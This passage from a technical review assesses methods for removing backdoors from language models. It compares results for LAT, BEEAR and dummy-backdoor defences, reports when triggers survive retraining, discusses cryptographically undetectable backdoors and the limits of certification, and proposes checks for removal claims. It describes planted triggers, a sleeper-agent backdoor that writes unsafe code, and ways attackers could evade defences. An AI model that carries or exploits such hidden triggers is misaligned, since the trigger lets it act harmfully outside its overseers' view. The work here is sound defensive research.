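A trigger may stop working after training for several reasons. One is coverage, as in the four-premise argument. Another is generalisation, where the adversary could not reach the trigger's state but the repair changed something that state shares with the states used in training. The training may also have overwritten the planted behaviour, in which case the perturbations hardly mattered. For example, if a backdoor only makes a model answer harmful requests, thousands of examples of refusing such requests may weaken it. General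 damage to the model may also weaken the backdoor.

Overwriting is the easiest of these to test for. If the backdoor fades just as much in a copy of the model trained on the same data without the perturbations, the perturbations did not help remove it. Testing the model's ordinary abilities shows whether the training damaged it.

To distinguish coverage from generalisation, a researcher needs the trigger to check whether the state it causes lies within the adversary's limits. A stronger test would repeat the training while keeping the adversary away from that state, for instance by deleting the part of each perturbation along the trigger shift. If the backdoor still disappeared, coverage was not necessary for removing it. None of the experiments below includes this stronger test.

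### Preference training with and without an adversary

Sheshadri and colleagues worked with five models from a public competition on finding backdoors. Each had learned, through tampered human feedback, to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a keyword. The researchers retrained each model with and without LAT, for 1,024 steps each, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. A separate model, trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, then scored the results, with higher scores for safer answers. The table shows the average scores for four of the five models.

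| Trigger | With trigger, before | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and LAT | Without trigger, after DPO and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

The fifth trigger, CalatheaOrnata, still produced a score of −12.7 after DPO alone. Sheshadri and colleagues report that DPO had embedded this backdoor more strongly, and they describe LAT as successful on all five triggers.

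DPO alone is the control for overwriting. On plain prompts, it made the models about as safe as DPO with LAT did (4.4 against 4.3 for the first trigger in the table), so both versions had learned from the preference data. That learning extended to prompts with the trigger only in the LAT version, which is good evidence that the perturbations mattered. But the comparison doesn't include random perturbations, so it can't show that the perturbations had to be adversarial.

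Judging by the last column, the triggers still seem to have some effect. If a model had stopped responding to its trigger, its scores with and without the trigger should be about equal. LAT closed 87% to 89% of the original gap for three of the triggers but only half of it for ILoveAppleJuice. An odd string in the prompt might slightly lower even a clean model's score, though probably not by 3.9 points. ILoveAppleJuice may move the activations further than the adversary's limit allowed, which anyone with the model and its trigger could check.

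In a second set of runs, the training prompts included a competitor's guesses at the triggers, which raised the scores after LAT to between 0.7 and 3.8 for the four triggers in the table. Starting from a guess presumably puts the adversary nearer the trigger's state, and it also supplies extra token positions, so the improvement is consistent with both coverage and generalisation. But training on the guesses also teaches the model directly to ignore similar strings, and for two of the four triggers the guesses improved the results of DPO alone more than those of LAT.

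General damage to the model can't explain the removals. Compared with DPO alone, LAT usually lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point. The largest drop was 2.3 points, in one of the runs with guessed triggers.

### Eight removals with a shared perturbation

Zeng and colleagues tested their method BEEAR, which uses one perturbation for all prompts, on eight backdoored models. For the first seven, the table shows how often the model failed to refuse a harmful request containing the trigger, as judged by keywords. For the eighth, it shows how many coding tasks led to unsafe code.

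| Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens at the end | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| 2 tokens at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% |
| 12 tokens at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| 2 tokens at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| 60 tokens, at both start and end | 82.5% | 0% |
| 8 tokens, planted through human feedback | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 8 tokens, planted through human feedback | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

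The two models backdoored through human feedback come from the same family as those in the LAT experiments, and Zeng and colleagues also scored them with a reward model. After BEEAR, one scored 2.71 with its trigger and 2.79 without, and the other scored 2.75 and 2.78, so by this measure the triggers had almost no effect left. This may be because a shared perturbation is better at finding what a trigger changes, or because the retrained models refuse harmful requests whatever else the prompt contains.

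The second possibility, a form of overwriting, is hard to exclude in this experiment. The 400 harmful requests for training and the 120 for testing came from the same collection, and the main results don't include a run without an adversary. The baseline that searches for actual tokens partly fills this gap. It also trained models to refuse under attack, but failed when the searched tokens were in the wrong place. Even when the tokens were in the right place, the trigger still worked 42% of the time with three searched tokens instead of 12. Training a model to refuse under any arbitrary attack is therefore not enough to remove these backdoors.

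The sleeper agent result is less impressive than it looks. The test had only 17 tasks, so a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing none. The defenders also aimed the adversary using held-out samples of the attacker's own unsafe code, which a real defender would not have.

### The same trojans, opposite results

Casper and colleagues compared LAT with input attacks (on pixels for images, token embeddings for text) and with random perturbations of the activations. They planted eight trojans in each model and retrained it on clean data. Since each method sacrifices some ordinary performance for robustness, they compared the best trade-offs each achieved. On images, LAT improved the trade-off for visible patches by 68% more than input attacks did. Its advantage was only 1.5% when the trigger was an object or pattern that occurs naturally in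 some images, and 1.0% on text classification.

The results for text generation were mixed. In two experiments, the researchers planted the same eight trojans in Llama-2-7b-chat, each pairing a keyword, such as "alpha", with a fixed nonsense sentence. LAT removed the trojans better than input-side attacks did when the other training text came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, but less well when it came from the BeaverTails dataset.

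The triggers and planted sentences were identical, so neither can explain the reversal. The two collections may have led the model to store the trojans differently, which would change the trigger shifts. Alternatively, the clean retraining may have erased the trojans to different degrees. Whatever the reason, LAT's success with a trigger in one model is a poor guide to its success with the same trigger in another.

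In some configurations, retraining entrenched the trojans, meaning the model assigned more probability to the planted sentences than it had before. This doesn't measure how much more often the model would write them. Entrenchment occurred with LAT, input-side attacks and random perturbations, and DPO apparently entrenched CalatheaOrnata without any perturbations. So a trojan becoming more entrenched under LAT is not evidence that the adversary failed to match its trigger.

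### What random perturbations control for

The random perturbations had the same norm as the adversarial ones. If LAT removes a trojan and random perturbations don't, then neither the clean data nor the size of the perturbations can explain the removal. Casper and colleagues found that LAT at the best layer usually gave a better trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness than random perturbations did, although in text classification this did not hold for every balance of the two.

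Coverage depends on the size limit, the norm, the layer and the token positions, which can all be the same for random and adversarial perturbations. Both kinds of training then have the same perturbation set around the same model, at least at the start, so either both sets include the trigger's state or neither does. Coverage alone therefore can't explain why LAT does better than training on random perturbations. The explanation must involve which states the model trained on and how far good behaviour spread from them.

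The control also doesn't show that the search found anything specific to the trojan. An adversarial perturbation disturbs the output far more than a random one of the same length, so LAT also gives the model larger errors to correct. A stricter control would use perturbations that raise the loss by the same amount by causing an unrelated failure. If those removed the trojan equally well, the strength of the attack mattered more than its direction.

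### Reruns on newer models

The removal experiments above date from 2024, and their language models had about 7 billion parameters or fewer. Researchers have since rerun BEEAR on newer but not much larger models, with less consistent results.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tried it on three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure, and each made the model answer harmful requests. The paper also tested plain training on refusals, the control missing from the original. Its own method plants a second backdoor, the dummy, with a known trigger and trains the model to refuse when that trigger is present. The table shows how often the original trigger worked and how helpful the model was on a scale of 0 to 10.

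| | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Plain refusal training | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Removing a dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| Helpfulness before training | 5.30 | 5.21 | 5.04 |
| Helpfulness after BEEAR | 1.59 | 4.74 | 4.56 |

After BEEAR, the random-string trigger had the lowest success rate, but helpfulness collapsed in that model, so the rate may be low just because the model was refusing nearly everything. For the sentence-structure trigger, plain refusal training achieved most of the reduction. The perturbations made a clear difference for the Shakespearean-style trigger without ruining the model, but that trigger still worked more than half the time.

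In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), Zeng, Niu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind BEEAR, tested BEEAR on the same model with two ways of poisoning the training data. Dirty-label poisoning adds the trigger to examples of one class and relabels them as another. Clean-label poisoning adds it only to examples already in the target class, so every label stays correct. The tests covered news topics, film reviews and harmful requests, with three kinds of trigger for each. BEEAR reduced the average success rate of dirty-label backdoors to 17%, but clean-label backdoors still worked about 90% of the time.

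The undefended success rates beside these results seem to belong to another model, Gemma-2-9B. But the paper's undefended rates for news topics and film reviews are above 90% for both models, so the contrast holds. The tasks and kinds of trigger were also the same for both types of poisoning, so it is unlikely that BEEAR failed because the defender targeted the wrong behaviour.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues explain the difference using sparse autoencoders. They compared clean and poisoned versions of Gemma-2-9B, with and without the trigger, and examined the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. Between 27 and 35 of these features were active mainly when the poisoned model was given the trigger in the dirty-label models, compared with only 10 to 16 in the clean-label models. More of the clean-label features were also active on ordinary text. A perturbation might easily reproduce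 a feature that only the trigger activates, but a feature that ordinary text also activates is harder to isolate, and harder to suppress without harming the model.

This account is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the backdoors and did not examine BEEAR's perturbations. They showed that other changes to activations can suppress clean-label backdoors. Resetting selected features to their values in a clean model, each time the model runs, kept the success rate at or below 15.4% for both kinds of poisoning. The trigger's signal is therefore accessible in the activations, and BEEAR either failed to find it or failed to train it away.

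Both of these papers propose a rival defence, and it is easy to tune a competitor's method badly. Their results for CROW, another defence, also conflict. On the same model with similar triggers, CROW reduced dirty-label success rates to about 16% in one paper and had little effect in the other. A third rerun, in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), used models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and an attack called EmbedX. BEEAR worked consistently on Qwen models, but on a 1-billion-parameter Llama it left the attack's success essentially unchanged on one set of harmful requests and slightly increased it on another. EmbedX constrains how the trigger moves the model's internal representations, which may make the backdoor harder to find with a shared perturbation. Zeng and colleagues had suggested that attackers might try something like this.

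### Removals that use a different trigger

The dummy backdoor in the table above outperformed BEEAR on all three triggers, even though its training did not search for the unknown trigger's state and only paired a different trigger, the word "BadMagic", with refusals. Plain refusal training did much worse, so ordinary overwriting does not fully explain the result, and the repair must have spread from the states "BadMagic" causes to those the unknown trigger causes.

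This is less surprising given how similar the shifts were. Over the middle and later layers, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* found cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 between the average shifts caused by two triggers of the same type, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. All of these triggers made the model answer harmful requests, so much of the similarity may come from that shared behaviour. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful answers.

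*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* found the same kind of spread between different behaviours. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore a trigger for German, or triggers that changed the text to upper or lower case, also disabled a trigger for French. Training on clean text for just as long did not. But two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", were almost unaffected by removing the other kinds. All the triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the model may partly have learned to ignore such sequences.

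The paper also compared how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the network. The more closely these changes resembled those made by directly removing a given backdoor, the less often that backdoor still worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. The resemblance may partly result from the removal rather than cause it. Once a model stops switching to French, its activations on triggered prompts will probably resemble those of any other model that has stopped.

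Such spread may occur because many backdoors depend on the same few features, so a repair aimed at one also disables others. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) reports five sparse autoencoder features that several backdoors in Qwen3-8B had in common. Amplifying a feature often produced the planted behaviour without the trigger, and suppressing one often stopped the trigger from working.

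However, the feature that best produced a behaviour was often not the one the trigger depended on. For a backdoor that made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, amplifying one feature produced the wrong answer on 89% of plain prompts, but suppressing it did not reduce the trigger's success. Suppressing a different feature reduced that success by 96%. Adding a direction trained to separate aligned from misaligned behaviour produced the misjudgement on every plain prompt, but suppressing it reduced the trigger's success by only 3.8%. As with the German trigger in Gaperon, an adversary could therefore settle on a direction that the trigger does not depend on.

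### How far success supports coverage

Strictly speaking, coverage was impossible in most of the successful removals, because the triggers add token positions that a plain prompt lacks. The backdoors mostly disappeared anyway, so these removals must have worked through generalisation, overwriting or both.

The successful removals still support a looser kind of coverage, in which the adversary reaches states that later layers process much like the trigger's. The best evidence is the large gap between DPO alone and DPO with LAT, since the training data were the same and only the perturbations differed. The evidence from BEEAR is weaker because some of its success comes from plain refusal training and some from damage to the model. The clean-label failures show that the adversary doesn't always reach such states, or that good behaviour learned on the states it reaches doesn't always spread to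 the trigger's.

None of this shows that the perturbations reproduce the trigger's internal state, because a removal experiment measures only whether the trigger works after training, not what perturbation the adversary found. Training can remove a backdoor even when the adversary pushes in a different direction from the trigger, as in the made-up model with two activations. Something similar happened in a real model with the dummy backdoor, where using one trigger's states disabled another trigger. A failed removal doesn't rule out reproduction either, because the adversary might reach the trigger's state without the model learning from it.

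LAT's uneven results make a useful test possible. If LAT works by reproducing the internal state the trigger causes, its perturbations should resemble the trigger shift more closely for SpyL4bb, where it closed most of the gap, than for ILoveAppleJuice, where it closed only half. With only five models, the result would be suggestive at best, but the test would require little more than saving the perturbations during training and running each model once with its trigger.

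## What a mismatch means for a claim that a backdoor is gone

Saying that a backdoor is gone is a much stronger claim than reporting that its trigger now works 5% of the time, because it covers every prompt that could contain the trigger, including those nobody tested. The 5% measurement would support the claim fairly well if the training perturbations matched the state the trigger causes. Otherwise, or if nobody checked, the claim needs other evidence.

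### What attack success rate leaves out

Attack success rate measures how often the trigger produces the planted behaviour, but some tests count only one exact form of it. Suppose the trigger makes a model answer every request with "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." If the repaired model writes "We are sorry" instead, its attack success rate on such a test is zero, but the backdoor still works. In a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with this kind of backdoor, disabling 32 attention heads reduced exact matches to about 65% of triggered prompts, but the model still refused about 99% of them.

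A fairer measure is how much of the model's ordinary quality has returned. Let *q* be the share of good answers on triggered prompts after the repair, and $q_0$ the share one would expect without the trigger. The remaining effect of the backdoor is then

$$1 - \frac{q}{q_0}$$

which is 0 for a full recovery and 1 if no answer is good. Subtracting a vector from the same model's activations seemed to remove about 95% of the backdoor by exact match. But at most 30% of the answers were good, against an expected 66%, so more than half of the backdoor's effect remained. The two measures also favoured different layers, 20 for exact match and 11 for good answers.

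A low attack success rate may also mean that the model refuses nearly everything, as in the rerun of BEEAR where helpfulness collapsed. Researchers should therefore report helpfulness alongside the attack success rate.

A measured success rate of zero also means little without the number of tests. If a trigger works in none of *n* independent tests, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. BEEAR reduced one trigger's success rate to 0% on 120 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of 2.5%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

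### Lower bounds and certificates

Better measurement still covers only the triggers that researchers test. The coverage argument promised more, since it would apply to any trigger whose state lies in the perturbation set *S*. But its third premise, that the model behaves well throughout *S*, is a claim about the worst case. Write $\mathcal{L}(\delta)$ for the loss on the good output under a perturbation δ, and δ\* for the perturbation that the adversary finds. Then

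$$\mathcal{L}(\delta^*) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \text{ allowed}} \mathcal{L}(\delta) \;\le\; U$$

where *U* is any number that provably cannot be smaller than the worst case. A gradient attack supplies only the number on the left, which is a lower bound. If the attack succeeds, the premise is false. If it fails, the worst case may still be much worse than anything the attack found. Training reduces the left-hand number, because the developer trains on the very states the adversary finds, so it can never establish the premise by itself.

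Testing random perturbations doesn't rule out a remaining backdoor. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations, the allowed perturbations form a ball, and the model misbehaves throughout a smaller ball inside it with half the radius. The smaller ball takes up about 1 part in 10<sup>1,233</sup> of the allowed volume, so random points would in practice never land in it.

A certificate is a proof that supplies *U*. Casper and colleagues suggested that LAT might help give stronger assurances of robustness because activation attacks are a relaxation of input attacks. Such an assurance would need a certificate for the trained model. The first step would be to express "behaves well" as a number, such as the score of a safe token minus that of a harmful one. A bound on that difference covers only one token of one answer, and a harmful answer can begin in many ways. The bound would also have to hold around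 every prompt to which an attacker might add the trigger. Starting the proof at a middle layer helps a little because it can skip the layers below.

### How far certificates reach

Most verifiers push a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of how this loses precision. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let a layer compute

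$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the sum is $2x_1$, which also lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that has kept only the two ranges computes a range of −4 to 4 for the sum, because it combines extremes that cannot occur together, and such errors grow with depth.

More careful methods keep track of how the values depend on one another. Complete methods also split the set into cases until they prove the property or find a counterexample. For ReLU networks, the problem is NP-complete, so a complete method may take exponentially long. Memory is also a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two graphics processors and completed a proof for a ResNet that classifies CIFAR-100 images, a far smaller problem than verifying a language model.

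Attention makes the task harder. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) compared certified bounds with attacks on synthetic attention problems. The margin is positive when the model is right, so an attack succeeds if it makes the margin negative.

| Tokens | Average margin under the strongest attack found | Average certified lower bound | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.20 | 18% |
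| 16 | 0.09 | −0.43 | 0.7% |
| 128 | 0.01 | −0.53 | 0% |

The true worst case lies somewhere between the second and third columns. With 128 tokens, the attacks don't show that the model is fragile on average, and the certificates don't show that it is robust. The method did better on a real but easy task, certifying 78% of images when a small model had to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It certified only 1% when the model had to recognise all ten digits under pixel changes of the same size.

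*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proved that certifying even a single attention head is NP-hard when every activation may vary within its own range, as under an L∞ limit, because the perturbation can change both the head's query and the keys it is compared with. The paper also developed a tighter approximate certificate and tested it on each head of GPT-2 small separately, with prompts of about 20 tokens. When each vector a head reads could change by 2% of its length, the gap between the certified bound and the strongest attack found was typically 21% of the range over which the output could move. Certifying one head at the 13th token took a median of more than six minutes. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and a bound for the whole model would also have to account for how they interact.

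Researchers also use the word "certificate" for weaker claims about language models. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies simplified copies of TinyLlama's layers, but its certificates cover only the errors measured on a chosen set of prompts. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) bounds the probability that SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in a prompt, stops an attack. The bound assumes that the attacker cannot adapt to those alterations, and it doesn't cover changes to activations. None of these methods comes close to certifying the sets used in LAT, which can span four layers of a 7-billion-parameter model.

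### What each kind of mismatch costs

Since no certificate is available, the evidence that a backdoor is gone depends on how the perturbations relate to the trigger's state.

The state the trigger causes may lie outside *S* because the size limit is too small, because the trigger adds token positions, or because the lower layers changed during training. The backdoor can then survive, and even a perfect certificate for *S* would not rule that out, because it would not cover the triggered state. The backdoor may still disappear if the repair extends beyond *S*, but showing this requires testing the trigger.

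If the trigger's state lies inside *S* but the optimiser never goes near it, the backdoor's survival depends on generalisation. How far good behaviour must extend depends on the distance *r* between the trigger's state and the nearest state the model trained on. If the loss changes by at most *K* per unit of distance, then

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{trigger's state}) \le \mathcal{L}(\text{nearest trained state}) + Kr$$

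If the loss at the trained state is 0.1, *K* is 0.5 and the distance is 1, the loss at the trigger's state is at most 0.6. At a distance of 10, the bound is 5.1, which would allow almost any behaviour. Proving that *K* is small for a large model is itself a certification problem, but the formula shows why the adversary's distance from the trigger's state matters even when *S* contains that state.

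If the set is much larger than necessary, a guarantee over it would still rule out the backdoor but would be harder to obtain. For small perturbations, Ataei's certificate overestimates the worst case by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the radius, so doubling the radius roughly quadruples the error. Beyond some size, no useful model could behave well throughout the set.

A mismatch is most misleading when the adversary, like some subspace patches, produces the bad behaviour through a pathway that the trigger doesn't use. Training blocks the adversary's pathway, so its attacks begin to fail, and resistance to some text attacks may also improve. Every measurement the defender can see then improves, even though the trigger can still cause the behaviour through its own pathway.

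Only someone who knows the trigger can tell these situations apart. They can measure how far the trigger's state is from *S* and from the states the adversary visited, and then check which components each state activates.

### Other inputs that activate the same backdoor

A repair might also stop the known trigger while leaving most of the backdoor in place. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for this in image classifiers. They first computed the average trigger shift at the last hidden layer, using the real trigger, and scaled it to length 1. Call this direction $\hat{d}$. They then searched for small pixel changes that turn an image *x* into an image *x*′ with a high value of

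$$-\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x')), t\big) + \beta\, f(x')\cdot\hat{d}$$

where *t* is the backdoor's target class. The first term rewards reaching that class, and the second, weighted by β, rewards moving the activations the way the trigger does. They call the resulting pixel changes alternative triggers, although each one is computed for a single image.

The table shows how often each kind of trigger worked after two defences, BAN and NAD, were applied to ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. BAN retrains the model while adversarial noise disturbs its neurons, so it is closely related to LAT. NAD retrains the model to imitate the internal attention patterns of a clean one. With ten classes, chance is about 10%.

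| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

By the usual measure, both defences nearly or completely removed most of these backdoors, but Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor survives in the activations and that other inputs can still reach it.

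The results are weaker evidence than they look because the experiments lack an important control. Abad and colleagues tried the original triggers on clean models, but don't report running their new attack on those models. Small pixel changes can push most classifiers into almost any class, even without a backdoor, so some of the alternative triggers may be ordinary adversarial images. Reaching the backdoor region doesn't rule this out, because the region is defined as all states that the final layer assigns to the target class, including those of genuine images of that class. Alignment with the trigger shift is also unsurprising, because the attack optimizes for it. Abad and colleagues describe their explanation as a proof that alternative triggers must exist, but it depends on assumptions about the trained network, such as certain leftover terms being small.

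In a more direct experiment, they moved the activations of clean images in a BadNets model along $\hat{d}$. Moving them by 60% of the trigger shift's length raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90%. An attack can therefore produce the planted label without fully reproducing the trigger's state, at least at the last hidden layer.

They also found that the target class was among the least common outcomes of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10. This conflicts with Mu and colleagues' finding that more than 40% of such attacks ended in that class. If an untargeted search can miss a backdoor known to be present, a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that a model is clean.

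Whether or not the alternative triggers use the backdoor, the experiments point to a risk for defences that work on activations. Retraining could stop the lower layers from sending the known trigger to the dangerous state while the upper layers still respond to that state as before. Abad and colleagues suspect this is what happened, and recommend that defences target the corresponding region of activation space. LAT is already meant to do this, but it succeeds only if its perturbations reach that region and training changes how the upper layers respond to it.

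### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

The discussion so far assumes an attacker who makes no special effort to hide the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that a defender who can only query the model, and who lacks the secret key, cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original versions differ. The paper also shows that, for certain training methods, even a defender who can read all the weights and the training data cannot distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. Some of the backdoors also persist through further training by gradient descent.

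This limits certificates as well as detection. Suppose honest training produces robust classifiers, and an attacker can produce backdoored ones that no efficient test can distinguish from them. An efficient certifier is one such test. It must reject the backdoored classifiers, since certifying one would be an error, so it must also reject nearly all the robust ones. The same applies to a certificate over activations if its perturbation set contains the states of the backdoored inputs.

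The stronger of these results don't yet apply to large language models. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the result for defenders who can read the weights covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Later work extends it to language models, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the extension depends on a kind of code obfuscation that is still far from practical.

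According to the summary in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) write cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights to make the backdoor "unelicitable", meaning that even a defender with the weights cannot set it off. A search for triggering inputs should therefore find nothing. An activation adversary might still activate the backdoor by intervening after the cryptographic check, as Jermyn proposed, unless the attacker has also hidden the later computation.

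Kaneko shows that attackers cannot get this kind of protection by poisoning labels. To install a backdoor from labelled examples, a training procedure must learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so an attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

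Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on one number at a secret position, the attacker's models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

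The theorem covers backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned data, as many in LAT experiments were. A cryptographically hidden trigger rule therefore does not explain LAT's failure to remove such a backdoor. But the theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which LAT is designed to work without, and learning the trigger's rule does not by itself remove the backdoor.

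### Removal without detection

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their idea is easiest to follow for a program that adds numbers modulo 100 and is right on most inputs, but may have a few corrupted ones. To compute 17 + 25, pick a random number, say 40, and ask for three other results:

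1. 17 + 40 = 57
2. 25 − 40 = 85 (modulo 100)
3. 57 + 85 = 42 (modulo 100)

The last result is the answer to the original question. An attacker who corrupted only 17 + 25 gains nothing, because the program never receives that question. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The guarantee depends on the task, not the model. It works for addition because the answer to one question can be computed from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple Boolean functions. They assume nothing about how the attacker built the backdoor, so the methods work even if the backdoor is undetectable. But no one has shown that writing code or answering questions has this kind of structure.

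Averaging a model's predictions over small random changes to an input is a standard defence against adversarial images, but it doesn't guarantee protection against backdoors, because an attacker who controls the model can also corrupt its predictions on nearby inputs. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proposed a defence of this kind, but it works only if the defender knows how large a change the backdoor uses. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can choose a change that evades the defence. LAT has the same weakness, since an attacker who knows ε can try to plant a backdoor whose trigger shift is longer than ε.

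### Checks that a removal claim should pass

Researchers can test a removal method more strictly on backdoors they planted themselves. To apply the result to an unknown backdoor, a defender must argue that it is similar enough to the planted ones.

Researchers should first test triggers that played no part in developing the defence. They should fix the layer, the perturbation limit and the stopping point before they see how the model responds to the trigger, unlike in BEEAR's sweep over layers. The test set should include variants of each trigger, since rearranged words can still activate a backdoor. Searching for alternative triggers is also useful, provided that researchers run the same search on a clean model that has received the same defence. If the repaired model is much easier to push into the planted behaviour than the clean one, part of the backdoor probably remains.

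The second check is to measure the trigger shift again at several layers after training. Researchers can compare it with the shift before training and with the shift that the same string causes in a model that never had the backdoor.

| Finding after training | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The shift is no larger than in the clean model | The layers up to that point no longer treat the trigger as special |
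| The shift is still large, but the planted behaviour is gone | The model still recognises the trigger, but later layers no longer act on it |
| The shift is small, but adding the *old* shift produces the planted behaviour | The later part of the backdoor is intact, and another input might reach it |
| The shift is longer than the adversary's limit | Coverage at that layer cannot explain the removal |

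Part of the old shift reflected the planted behaviour itself, so the shift should shrink somewhat once the behaviour stops. Training may also change how the model represents the signal, in which case adding the old shift could fail even though the later part of the backdoor still works.

The third check is to retrain the repaired model on ordinary data and see whether the trigger starts working again. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a few examples were enough to revive abilities that safety training had seemed to remove. They also cite a comparison of such training to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. The sleeper agent backdoor similarly came back after the pirate training.

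Researchers can also measure how quickly the repaired model relearns the backdoor from new poisoned examples. If it needs 20 examples and a comparable clean model needs 200, the repair has left much of the mechanism in place, even if the trigger's success rate was zero before retraining.
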